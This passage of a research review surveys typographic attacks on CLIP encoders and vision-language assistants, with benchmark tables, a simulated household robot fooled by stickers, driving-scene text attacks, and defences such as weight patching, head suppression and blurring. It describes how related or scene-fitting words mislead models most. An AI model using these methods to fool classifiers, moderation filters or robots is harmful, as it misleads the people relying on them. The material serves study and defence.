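Across all 99 encoders, SCAM shows no clear relation between size and the fall in accuracy, although one might expect a larger encoder to learn that a note is weak evidence about the thing beside it. Liu and colleagues give a closer comparison of five sizes of CLIP encoder trained on LAION-2B, the largest with about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. The last column gives results for a new set of ImageNet photographs to which an image-editing program had added wrong labels in realistic styles.

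| Encoder | RTA-100: object named | RTA-100: attack word named | Disentangling: object named | PAINT: object named | Edited ImageNet: object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.3% | 30.8% | 52.2% | 60.2% | 54.6% |
| Large | 54.6% | 39.0% | 51.7% | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| Huge | 53.4% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 49.5% | 56.6% |
| Giant | 50.3% | 45.8% | 58.3% | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| BigG | 61.0% | 32.5% | 48.3% | 49.5% | 62.3% |

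On RTA-100, the attack word fooled encoders more often with each step up in size to the Giant encoder, then less often for the largest. The encoders rank differently on the other sets, and many of the differences on PAINT and Disentangling could be chance because those sets are so small. As on RTA-100, the middle sizes were weakest on SCAM, where the five encoder sizes trained on LAION-2B scored 69.2%, 62.5%, 63.0%, 61.9% and 70.9%.

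On ordinary photographs of the categories in the last column, accuracy rises from about 75% for the smallest encoder to about 85% for the largest. Wrong labels lower accuracy by 20 to 27 points at every size, and the larger encoders do not lose less than the smaller ones.

These measurements all use a zero-shot classifier with short labels, so they don't show whether the encoder still represents the object. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* by adding longer captions to the list of labels. For a photograph of a cat with "dog" written on it, they added captions such as an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on top of it. On 500 ImageNet photographs with a wrong word written on them, this raised accuracy by 30 percentage points for a Base-size CLIP and 58 for a Large one.

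So the embedding contains information about both the cat and the word, at least for these pictures. The gain is larger than a user could expect in practice, because the captions contained the exact attack word, which a person or program would first have to read from the picture.

### The first tests on assistants

An assistant could in principle tell the note from the object. The first large tests, in 2024, found that it often did not.

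Cheng and colleagues digitally added wrong answers to photographs and gave assistants a choice between the right answer and the written one. LLaVA-1.5 identified the object correctly in 97.8% of the clean photographs and 35.6% of the altered ones. The added text also lowered its accuracy from 89.5% to 59.5% on questions about colour, and from 88.3% to 45.7% on questions that need everyday knowledge. InstructBLIP, another assistant, fell from 97.8% to 66.4% on objects. Small or faint lettering had less effect, but letters only six pixels high still lowered accuracy by 11 points.

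In these photographs, the word could also cover part of the object. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, avoided this by writing the text on white strips above and below the picture. They used five image collections that require fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog or models of car, so the assistants made many mistakes even without any text.

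| Assistant | No text | Random wrong class | Similar wrong class | Wrong class with a supporting description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Average | 52.9% | 36.4% | 25.9% | 19.7% |

MiniGPT-4 lost the least accuracy, but it was poor at both reading and the task, much like the barely trained encoders in SCAM. GPT-4V's results are more useful. Text naming a random class had little effect on it, but text naming a class similar to the correct one cut its accuracy by almost half. Adding a plausible sentence in support of the wrong answer increased the loss, while a sentence written for another picture did not. GPT-4V apparently compared the text with the picture, so text that nearly matched the picture misled it most.

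### Related words and unrelated words

Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, also found that words related to the picture mislead models more than random ones. They measured relatedness by how close CLIP's embedding of each word was to its embedding of the photograph. Using close words instead of random ones improved the attack's success rate against CLIP by 21%. When InstructBLIP had to choose between the right label and the written one, its accuracy fell from 62% to 49% with random words and from 63% to 39% with close ones.

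The close words in this study were not always ones a person would call related. The program chose the name of a butterfly family for a photograph of a dragonfly, "ballplayer" for a baseball, and "sidewinder", a snake, for a pizza. The misled classifier also often answered with a third label, neither the object nor the attack word. A test that counts only answers matching the attack word will miss those errors.

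The odds rule from the apple example explains much of this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dog's appearance favours the right breed over a similar one by 5 to 1, and over "pizza" by a million to one. If a written label makes its own class 1,000 times more likely, the similar breed wins by 200 to 1, but "pizza" still loses by 1,000 to 1. Plausible labels would mislead a model that weighed text and appearance this way, but absurd ones would not, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4V. LLaVA-1.5 lost nearly half its accuracy when the labels named random classes, so it seems to have given the text far more weight.

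The effect of added text also depends on how it relates to the user's question. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of added text on 100 questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly. The text had the most effect when it was a possible answer to the question and fitted the scene, and the least when neither was true.

SCAM's attack words have nothing to do with the objects beside them, so someone who wanted to cause a particular mistake could presumably succeed more often than SCAM's averages suggest. But SCAM offers the attack word as one of only two possible answers, and an assistant that describes a picture freely might never mention it.

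### Newer assistants and larger language models

Westerhoff and colleagues also gave their photographs to twelve assistants, with the same choice between two answers.

| Assistant | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% |
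| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The three LLaVA models are the most informative because they all use the same OpenAI encoder. As a zero-shot classifier, that encoder named 33.9% of the objects. With the largest language model attached, the assistant named 84.9%. The encoder's patch vectors must therefore have contained enough information about the object to give the right answer, even though the single embedding favoured the word. This supports the argument that a later stage can ignore text it receives. However, the language models differ in more than size, and neither LLaVA nor Gemma improved steadily with size.

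The larger assistant also reads better. On questions about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.6 scores 69.3% with the 34-billion-parameter language model and 64% to 65% with language models of around 7 billion parameters. In this family, the assistant that read better also made fewer errors from misleading text. Westerhoff and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the opposite relation across assistants, so better reading does not guarantee fewer of these errors.

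Westerhoff and colleagues found that a sturdier encoder did not make LLaVA-1.5 less vulnerable to handwritten notes. They replaced OpenAI's encoder with CLIPA, which had scored 74.8% on the notes by itself. With CLIPA, the assistant named 45.5% of the objects, compared with 54.7% for the original. It also did worse on blank notes (89.7% against 97.2%), so the handwriting lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both versions, 44.2 points with CLIPA and 42.5 with OpenAI's encoder.

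The experiment used one small language model and no tuning, and the new assistant was worse at nearly everything, but results from Gemma 3 are consistent with it. Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder. SigLIP encoders score about 85% on these photographs by themselves, yet the two smaller Gemma 3 assistants score below 60%. An encoder's good score as a zero-shot classifier evidently does not carry over to an assistant that uses its patch vectors.

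All of these assistants now have successors. The result for GPT-4o, released in 2024, suggests that unrelated words on sticky notes were already only a small problem for the best systems. SCAM does not include related words, which are the harder test.

### Telling a model to ignore the text

Qraitem and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling their four assistants not to trust the writing. GPT-4V improved the most and LLaVA-1.5 improved a little, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 got worse. None regained the accuracy it had on images without text.

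In SCAM, warning the assistants "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" made almost no difference. But they had to reply with a single letter, so they had no chance to work out which part of the picture was the attack.

Cheng and colleagues had more success by asking the model to describe the picture. With the plain question, the added text lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 42.3 points over all four kinds of task. Asking the model to concentrate on colours, shapes and composition reduced the loss to 31.6 points. Asking it to describe the picture in detail, go over the details again and then answer reduced the loss to 18.2 points. Adding an instruction to ignore the text helped further, and the smallest loss they report is 13.9 points.

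A description probably helps because the assistant names the object in its own words before choosing an answer. Newer assistants often write out their reasoning without being asked, which might have a similar effect, but none of these studies tested that. A blanket instruction to ignore text would be useless when the user wants to know what a sign says. RIO-Bench tests assistants both on questions where they should ignore the text and on questions where they need to read it.

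### A household robot in simulation

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) used a simulated home to test a robot that has to find an object by name, pick it up and carry it to another place.

The robot uses a CLIP encoder to identify objects. It crops each object it detects, compares the crop with the target's name, and accepts the best match if the cosine similarity is above 0.28. Without stickers, the right objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The researchers put a sticker with the target's name on a surface closer to the robot's starting point than the target.

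The available test set has 1,199 tasks, but the robot completed only 10 of them even without a sticker. In another 49, it did everything except put the object down properly. Iranmanesh and Liu used these 59 tasks because in the others they could not have told the sticker's effect from the robot's usual failures.

The robot picked the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks, or 67.8%. In 37 it picked up the sticker. In the other three it took an object that stood in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the lettering was visible in the background of the cutout. The robot also stores each label in a map of the room, and in several tasks it detected the sticker, kept exploring, and later returned to collect it.

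With 59 tasks, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, but the experiment's design limits what can be concluded more than the sample size does. The original robot uses a different object detector, which the researchers say is not fooled by printed words. They added the CLIP component to represent other robots that rely on such encoders. They also report misleading EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent that uses CLIP but cannot pick anything up. The simulator lets the robot grasp anything close enough without modelling the contact, so it is unclear whether a real gripper could have lifted the sticker.

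The way the robot tests for a match also makes the attack easy. It checks only whether something resembles the word "cup" closely enough, not whether "a sticker that reads cup" would be a better description. Iranmanesh and Liu show that no threshold would solve this, because the sticker and the real object score in the same range. A longer list of candidate descriptions might, judging by Cheng and colleagues' results with more detailed captions, but the robot study did not try one.

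### Words that fit into a street scene

In driving, an attacker would have reason to make a word look like part of the scene. Cao and colleagues wrote words onto surfaces such as walls and signs, choosing the wording and placement to suit each picture and question. One of their tests used LingoQA, a set of questions about recorded driving scenes.

GPT-4o answered 47.1% of these questions wrongly without added text. A wrong answer written across the middle of the picture raised this only to 50.9%, while text that fitted the scene raised it to 73.4%, roughly halving the share of right answers. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of wrong answers rose from 65.6% to 80.0%.

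The high error rates on clean pictures show that these assistants were already unfit to advise a driver, and nothing in the test steered a car. The team also printed some of the words, put them up in real places and took new photographs, which misled several assistants, including GPT-4o. They present four such scenes, enough to show that the effect can survive printing but too few to estimate how often it does.

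Misleading text, even when it fitted the scene, rarely fooled GPT-4o on simple object recognition, where its error rate rose from 0.2% to 7.8%. On questions that need everyday knowledge, the rate rose from 6.6% to 39.0%. GPT-4o seems to rely on text more when the picture alone doesn't settle the answer. This is sensible when the text is accurate, as when a driver trusts a sign about something out of view.

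Text in an image may also be taken as an instruction, a separate problem that *CHAI* (2025) studies in drones and ground vehicles.

### Harm in actual use, and mistakes from innocent text

Nearly all of this evidence comes from staged tests. Researchers chose the words, put them where the model would read them, and often offered the attack word as one of two answers. None of these studies documents harm caused by misleading text in a system that people were using. They show that many models have the weakness, but they cannot show how often anyone exploits it.

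Attacks that add text to a picture could matter in some published uses of CLIP. Wang and colleagues list detecting unknown objects on roads, hateful content, fake news and illegal outdoor advertising, though they attacked none of these systems. Content moderation looks the most exposed, because the person trying to get past the filter also chooses the picture and can easily add text to it. Misleading a household robot is harder, because someone has to enter the house to place a sticker.

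Ordinary text could cause the same mistakes without an attacker. Many brands share their names with unrelated things, as with Penguin books, Shell petrol and Camel cigarettes. An encoder that gives the word too much weight might classify a Penguin paperback as a bird. Watermarks and website names appear on photographs of all kinds of objects, and a box may be labelled with the name of something it no longer contains.

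The attack studies do not measure how often this happens. SCAM's photographs with blank notes include many packaged goods. Encoders named nearly all of them correctly, but the only other answer available was an unrelated word that did not appear on the package. The three cases in which the robot read a sticker behind another object are closer to a mistake that could happen without an attack, since a poster on a kitchen wall could end up in an object's cutout in the same way.

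The studies of training data give some indirect evidence. Some web pictures matched their captions better after Lin's team erased a watermark or a name on a bag. In those pictures, text that was not meant as an attack had moved the embedding away from the subject, though not necessarily far enough to change an answer.

In the 500 image-caption pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted by hand, text that agreed with the caption was about four times as common as unrelated text beside a matching object. The pairs come from LAION, whose CLIP filter favours such agreement, so the ratio is probably lower in people's own photographs. Still, text that people put on things for ordinary reasons is mostly accurate, and reading it must also prevent some mistakes. Researchers could blur the text in ordinary photographs and count how many answers get better and how many get worse.

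## Editing a trained encoder so that it stops reading

Removing text from the training data, as Apple's team did, means training an encoder from scratch. Editing a finished encoder takes far less compute, and researchers have tried several ways of doing it since 2022. An edit could remove reading and leave object recognition intact if reading happens in its own part of the network, but it will damage recognition if the same parts do both jobs.

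### Where reading happens

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where text enters the class token, the vector that ends up representing the whole picture. They wrote wrong class names onto photographs of 100 kinds of object. They trained two simple classifiers on the class token after each layer of five CLIP encoders, one to name the object and one to name the written word.

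Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy on the word stayed low through the first half and then jumped. After the last layer, it was above 99% in all five encoders. The jump came just after a few attention heads that attend mostly to patches containing letters, so reading seems to depend on a few parts late in the network.

It is less clear what those parts pass on. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) asked whether encoders represent a word's meaning or only its appearance. They compared pairs of words that share a meaning but look different, such as "sofa" and "couch", with pairs that look alike but differ in meaning, such as "horse" and "house". The encoders distinguished meanings better in the later layers, but mostly because they distinguished spellings better. A clear difference in meaning appeared only in the final block.

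An edit that acts before the final block would then act on letter shapes. It could stop the encoder from detecting letters, but it could hardly target misleading words specifically, because a word is misleading only if its meaning doesn't match the object.

### Removing directions from the embedding

Materzyńska and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a projection to edit its output. The projection is a matrix *W* that shortens CLIP's 512-number embeddings by keeping some directions and discarding the rest. A penalty on the difference between *WW*ᵀ and the identity matrix keeps the retained directions at right angles to one another. They applied the same matrix to the embeddings of pictures and labels.

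An invented example shows how deleting a direction from the embedding can correct an answer. Suppose the embedding has three directions, for the look of an apple, the look of an iPod, and the letters "iPod". The label "apple" is (1, 0, 0), and the label "iPod" is (0, 0.6, 0.8) because CLIP has learned to match it with both the device and its name. A picture of an apple with a note reading "iPod" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its cosine is 0.6 with "apple" and 0.64 with "iPod", so CLIP wrongly chooses "iPod". Deleting the third number leaves (0.6, 0) for the picture, (1, 0) for "apple" and (0, 0.6) for "iPod". The picture's cosine is then 1 with "apple" and 0 with "iPod", but the embedding no longer contains what the note says.

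To find the directions to delete, the team took ImageNet photographs and wrote a word or a random string across a copy of each. They trained a "forget to spell" projection to place the copy near the original photograph and its object label, and far from the text written on it. They trained a "learn to spell" projection to do the opposite.

Reading needs only a fraction of the embedding's dimensions. A spelling projection with 128 dimensions picked the right word from 1,000 candidates for 67.7% of word images cropped from real scenes, compared with 69.4% for the full 512-dimensional embedding. A 64-dimensional version correctly named only 0.2% of ImageNet photographs, so the dimensions that hold spelling contain almost no information about objects.

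The separation was less clean in the other direction. The forgetting projection, which keeps 256 numbers, cut the score on the spelling test for real words from 76.3% to 1.4%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 56.7% to 50.4%. Halving the length of the embedding may account for part of that loss. On the team's 180 photographs with notes, object accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. The projected embedding still held some information about text. When a photograph had a word written on it, its embedding could be used to pick out the plain picture of that word from about 20,000 in 9% of cases, compared with 0.005% by chance.

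### Averaging weights, or changing the label

PAINT changes the weights of the encoder itself. Ilharco and colleagues, who describe it in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022), first fine-tune the encoder on photographs with wrong words added, with the object as the right answer. Fine-tuning for one task tends to spoil others, so they then take a weighted average of every weight before and after:

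$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

A small α keeps the encoder close to the original, and a large α gives more protection. The patch raised a Large CLIP encoder's accuracy on real photographs with notes by 41 percentage points, even though the training pictures had only computer-added text and showed other kinds of objects. Larger encoders were easier to mislead but also easier to patch.

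*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) adds one learned "word" to the label and leaves the encoder and its output unchanged. The word is a vector placed before the class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". It is trained with two losses. The first trains for the right answer on photographs with misleading text. The second penalises any difference between the probabilities for a clean photograph with and without the prefix, which keeps "[DP] dog" close in meaning to "dog". Without the second loss, accuracy on clean photographs fell by about six points instead of 0.6.

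They also compared the three methods on one Base-size encoder. The clean column gives the average over ten image collections, and the next column covers the same collections with wrong words added by computer. The last column gives the average over three sets of photographs with real notes.

| Edit | Clean pictures | Added words | Real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Forgetting projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
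| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The projection lost 12 points of accuracy on clean pictures, twice the loss its makers measured on ImageNet. On photographs of food, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 55.0%. The projection was trained on ImageNet photographs, and the directions it discarded evidently held much information about subjects that ImageNet covers less well. The edited model even did worse than the original on photographs of cars with added words (15.8% against 21.0%).

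PAINT gained eight points on real notes in this comparison, far fewer than the 41 its developers report. The smaller encoder may explain some of the difference, since it had less accuracy to recover. Azuma and Matsui also chose the settings for the competing methods, including α = 0.35, and other settings might have worked better for PAINT.

Defense-Prefix doesn't change the picture's embedding, so a user who wants to know what a note says can leave the prefix out and use the encoder's full ability to read. A search engine that has stored millions of embeddings could adopt the prefix without computing them again. The same prefix also worked, without further training, in an object detector built on CLIP. When the detector was given the objects' outlines, the prefix raised its score on pictures with added words from 25.0 to 41.0 and left its score on clean pictures almost unchanged.

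So a fixed embedding can partly serve two questions if the label indicates which one the user is asking. But this requires a class name to attach the prefix to, which an assistant that answers in free text doesn't have.

### Finding the heads that carry text

The remaining methods act inside the encoder, on the attention heads that bring text into the class token. Hufe and colleagues find these heads in three steps:

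1. They add text along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs that contain little text of their own, and measure what share of each head's attention to the patches falls on the lettering.
2. They rank all the heads by this share.
3. Starting from the top, they switch heads off one at a time and keep each one off if accuracy on attacked pictures improves. The search ends when clean accuracy has dropped by a full percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

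The search selected 8 of the 144 heads in the Base encoder and 24 to 29 in the larger encoders, which have up to 576 heads. The edit stops these heads from writing to the class token and changes nothing else.

To check that the heads really cause the errors, the team varied how much attention they pay to the picture. Let *a*₀ be the attention the class token pays to itself through such a head, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the attention it pays to the patches. The weights add up to 1. The edit replaces them with

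$$a'_0 = \alpha, \qquad a'_i = a_i\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_{j\ge 1} a_j} \quad \text{for } i \ge 1$$

(This α is unrelated to PAINT's.) Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to a patch with letters and 0.2 to a patch without. Setting α to 0.5 changes these shares to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, while setting it to 1 changes them to 1, 0 and 0, so the head brings in nothing from the picture. Attack words lost their effect as the team raised α and became more effective as they lowered it.

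A head can give text much of its attention without passing the text on, so in their sampling method, Liu and colleagues at the University of Virginia also examine what each head transmits. They draw about a thousand random directions in the space of each head's output. For each direction, they compute how strongly every patch pushes the output that way, counting only patches that push more than the attention-weighted average. A head scores high if most of this push comes from patches with text. They select heads that score at least one standard deviation above their layer's average.

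The whole procedure uses 1,280 pictures and takes between 8 and 46 seconds per encoder on one graphics processor. The search in *Dyslexify* took about an hour for the Base encoder and almost seven hours for the Huge one, though the paper reports that searching with a small part of the data finds nearly the same heads.

The same group followed this with a method that does not need added text. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a small network for each head that splits the head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any picture. They then look at the pictures that activate each feature most. If the feature responds to an object, these pictures resemble one another; they might all show Siamese cats, for example. If it responds to text, they show product labels, watermarks and engraved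 plaques, which have little in common except lettering. The average similarity of the pictures, which they call the Clarity Score, is therefore low for heads that carry text.

Another way to score heads is by how much of a feature's activation comes from patches with text, as in the sampling method. The breakdown into features adds little to this text-attribution score, since a simpler calculation without it ranked the heads at least as well.

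These heads respond to lettering in general. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the text-attribution ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98 for the Base encoder and 0.79 for the Huge one). This agrees with Wang and Ma's finding about letter shapes. New wording or a new typeface therefore probably won't get around the defence, though heavily warped or very faint lettering might. For the same reason, suppressing the heads affects a true label as much as a false one.

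### How well suppression works

The label-free study compares several edits on the same five encoders, from Base to BigG. The table gives averages over the five. The last column is for ImageNet photographs with wrong labels added by an image-editing program.

| Edit | Clean ImageNet photographs | RTA-100 | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
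| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| The same, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| The same, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

Editing the heads chosen by text attribution raised accuracy on RTA-100, the 1,000 photographs with misleading notes, from 55.1% to 70.8%, and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 0.4 points. The older sampling method reached 71.7% on RTA-100 in its own tests and lost 0.5 points on clean photographs. *Dyslexify* reached 68.5% on RTA-100 when its developers ran it with more data. Text attribution, the newest method, therefore has little or no advantage over the other two on this set.

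Liu and colleagues report their largest gain, 46.9 points, for the Huge encoder, but it comes from a set of fewer than 200 photographs.

The choice of heads matters. In each encoder, the group also switched off twenty random sets of late heads, all the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score. Depending on the encoder, this changed accuracy on attacked pictures by −5 to +8 points on average and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4 to 12 points.

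None of the edits makes an encoder immune to typographic attacks. In the sampling study, the Giant encoder predicted the attack word for 45.8% of the RTA-100 photographs before the edit and 23.4% afterwards. Text evidently also reaches the class token through routes other than the selected heads.

### Suppressing a head only when it reacts

The rows marked "gated" come from a version that edits a head only when it is unusually active. Hufe and colleagues had found a basis for this in one head of the Base encoder, which attended more to the patches when a picture contained text and more to the class token when it didn't. Many of the supposedly clean photographs that activated the head had a watermark or a copyright notice.

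The gate works with the size of a head's contribution to the class token, φ. Liu and colleagues run the encoder on photographs without text and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ for each selected head. For a new picture, they suppress the head only if

$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

If a head's contribution is normally 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and θ is 1, the gate suppresses it whenever the contribution exceeds 12. The extra computation is negligible.

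Gating reduced the average accuracy loss on clean photographs to 0.2 or 0.3 points, but lowered accuracy on the attack sets in the table by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The clearest benefit was for the BigG encoder with heads chosen by Clarity Score, where the loss on clean photographs fell from 3.3 points to 0.4.

Liu and colleagues say the edit does little harm because the gate rarely acts on clean pictures. That is doubtful for some of their settings. When they chose heads by text attribution, the best θ was only 0.25 for three of the five encoders. If the contributions roughly follow a bell curve, a head's contribution exceeds that threshold on about 40% of pictures without text.

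A more basic limit is that the gate reacts to any text, whether true or false. It suppresses the heads for a photograph of a pharmacy with its name over the door, and leaves the encoder intact only when there is nothing to read, as in a photograph of a dog in a field. Gating may therefore preserve object recognition without preserving much of the ability to read.

### What clean accuracy leaves out

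All these studies measure the harm from an edit mainly by accuracy on clean photographs, nearly always of objects that can be named without reading. An encoder could lose all ability to read and still score perfectly on such a test. A drop of 0.4 points shows that the edit does little harm to object recognition, which is a real achievement, but it doesn't show how much reading ability is lost.

Among the papers on head suppression, only *Dyslexify*, by Hufe and colleagues, directly measures how much reading ability is lost. An appendix reports a test in which the encoders were given pictures of single words, cropped from real scenes, and had to choose the right word from a shorter or longer list. The table shows the results for the shorter list beside accuracy on clean object photographs.

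| Encoder | Objects, before | Objects, after | Words, before | Words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74.4% | 75.0% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| Large | 79.8% | 79.5% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| Huge | 83.7% | 83.4% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| Giant | 83.2% | 82.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| BigG | 85.1% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

Object recognition changed by less than one point, while word recognition fell by 12 to 31 points. With a longer list of candidates, word recognition fell by 9 to 20 points. The Base encoder lost more than half its ability to read on this test, although its score on clean photographs rose slightly.

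The edit removes only part of the ability to read. The larger encoders still recognized about half of the words, which is consistent with their remaining vulnerability to attack words. The trade-off between reading and protection also varies by encoder. The Base encoder lost 30 points in reading and gained 12 on RTA-100, whereas the Huge one lost 12 and gained 15. An edit that gives the same protection with less loss of reading may therefore be possible, but finding one would require measuring both.

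The Virginia group's methods protect encoders somewhat better than *Dyslexify*, but they could well impair reading more. The sampling study didn't test reading. In the label-free study, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing these heads "trades away legitimate text perception" and leave measuring that loss to future work. Azuma and Matsui didn't test reading when they compared the projection, PAINT and their prefix. Materzyńska and colleagues did, because they aimed to remove the ability to spell.

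Even the word test in *Dyslexify* measures only part of the loss. It shows one word at a time, cropped to fill the picture, so it doesn't measure how well an edited encoder would tell a café from a pharmacy by the sign over the door, or salt from sugar by the label on the jar. In those cases the text helps to identify the object, so the edit should lower object accuracy too. Test sets of shopfronts and bottles have existed for years, and using one as a second "clean" test would measure the loss more fairly than adding more photographs of animals and food.

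### Blurring the text instead

Blurring the text in a picture is a much simpler defence than editing the encoder, and it can work better. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each picture, blurred every area it found and gave the result to the unedited encoder. On ImageNet photographs with added words, this beat *Dyslexify* at every encoder size, by 1.7 points for the Base encoder and 10.8 for the Giant one. Blurring raised the Giant encoder's accuracy from 46.7% to 79.6%. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed within 0.3 points of the original.

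Computer-added words are probably easier to detect than a handwritten note, so the result might be worse on real photographs. The detector also has to run on every picture, while an edited encoder needs no extra computation. Hufe and colleagues also argue that blurring reveals nothing about how the encoder works. That is a fair reason to study the heads, but it matters little to someone who only wants a reliable classifier.

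Blurring has the advantage of being easy to undo, because the encoder can still read and a system can skip the blurring when a user asks about the text. Suppressing heads is also reversible, because it happens while the encoder runs and does not change the weights. A system could leave the heads on for questions about writing and turn them off for questions about objects, but none of these studies tried this.

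### Suppressing heads inside an assistant

The gains nearly disappear when the encoder is part of a vision-language assistant. Many assistants have no class token, so Liu and colleagues set the whole output of the selected heads to zero for every patch. They tested seven assistants on RIO-Bench questions about objects in pictures with misleading text. Accuracy, averaged over three levels of difficulty, rose by between 0.0 and 1.7 points. The smallest Gemma 3 model went from 44.4% to 46.1%, and the largest InternVL3.5 model stayed at 53.1%. The edit changed accuracy on pictures without misleading text by between −0.3 and +0.6 points.

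The label-free study suggests that some of this small gain has little to do with text. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Liu and colleagues also switched off randomly chosen heads from the same layers. On the easiest questions, switching off the selected heads raised accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%, while switching off the random ones raised it to 51.8%. Switching off the selected heads worked better only on the hardest questions, by 0.9 points, and that comparison is rough because they made only one random draw. For Qwen3-VL-8B, switching off the selected heads added 67 right answers on the 3,166 easiest questions. Statistical tests indicate that this model's gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but Liu and colleagues did not compare them with the effect of switching off random heads.

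These results may differ from those with zero-shot classifiers because assistants use different outputs of the encoder. A CLIP classifier uses only the class token, and a few attention heads carry most of the information about text to it. An assistant's language model receives the patch vectors, and the vectors for patches that contain a word carry information about its letters even when those heads are switched off. Hufe and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method. The encoders in newer assistants were also trained much more on reading than the first CLIP was, so they may depend less on a few heads.

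RIO-Bench also has questions that require reading, but neither Virginia paper reports results on them. The edit may have only slightly reduced these assistants' ability to read, since it evidently removed little of the text's influence.

*QuISE* points out that outsiders can't edit a model's weights or heads when a company keeps the model private. Its method edits the picture instead. It finds text that affects the answer to the user's question and makes two new versions of the picture, replacing that text with words unrelated to the question and the scene. The method changes the original answer only if the answers to the two new versions agree. Like blurring, this leaves the model's ability to read intact.

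### Where an encoder that cannot read is useful

Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited encoders for safety-critical systems in which the risk of manipulation through text outweighs the benefit of reading it, rather than for general use. They advise against the encoders for any application that needs to read text.

Their example is WhyLesionCLIP, a Large CLIP encoder adapted to photographs of skin lesions. It works as a zero-shot classifier, so no later component can correct a misleading embedding. The team wrote wrong diagnoses onto the photographs and then searched for heads to switch off, as before. On a melanoma-detection collection, the added words lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. The edited encoder scored 81.4% with the words and 84.4% without them. On a larger collection of benign and malignant lesions, the words lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 55.2%, and the edit raised it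 only to 70.9%.

The case for removing the ability to read is good here, because the diagnosis depends on what the lesion looks like and words in the photograph should not affect it. Such a system loses practically nothing when it can no longer read. The danger is harder to judge, because the attacks were artificial and Hufe and colleagues give no example of anyone misleading a medical system this way. On two harder collections with seven or eight possible diagnoses, the classifier was right only about a third of the time even without added words, so text is not its most urgent problem.

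Blurring might protect a lesion classifier just as well, but the team tested it only on ImageNet photographs. The detector might also mistake part of a lesion for lettering and blur what the classifier has to examine.

The argument doesn't apply to all medical pictures. X-rays often carry a letter "R" to mark the patient's right side, and the team found that a related encoder for X-rays represents text more strongly than the one for skin, possibly for this reason. An encoder that ignored the marker could confuse the patient's left and right sides.

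Content moderation, which Hufe and colleagues list among CLIP's safety-relevant uses, is an even harder case. An encoder that can't read would resist harmless words added to get a forbidden picture past the filter, but it would also miss the text that makes many memes hateful.

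## Tests that demand reading and ignoring in the same scene

Content moderation requires both reading and ignoring text, but most tests measure only one of these abilities. An assistant can resist attack words by ignoring all text and do well on documents by treating all text as true.

In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) test both reading and ignoring text on the same photographs. Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, measures whether a model reads text in the image when the question calls for it and ignores it otherwise, which they call selective text use.

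### Four cases from each photograph

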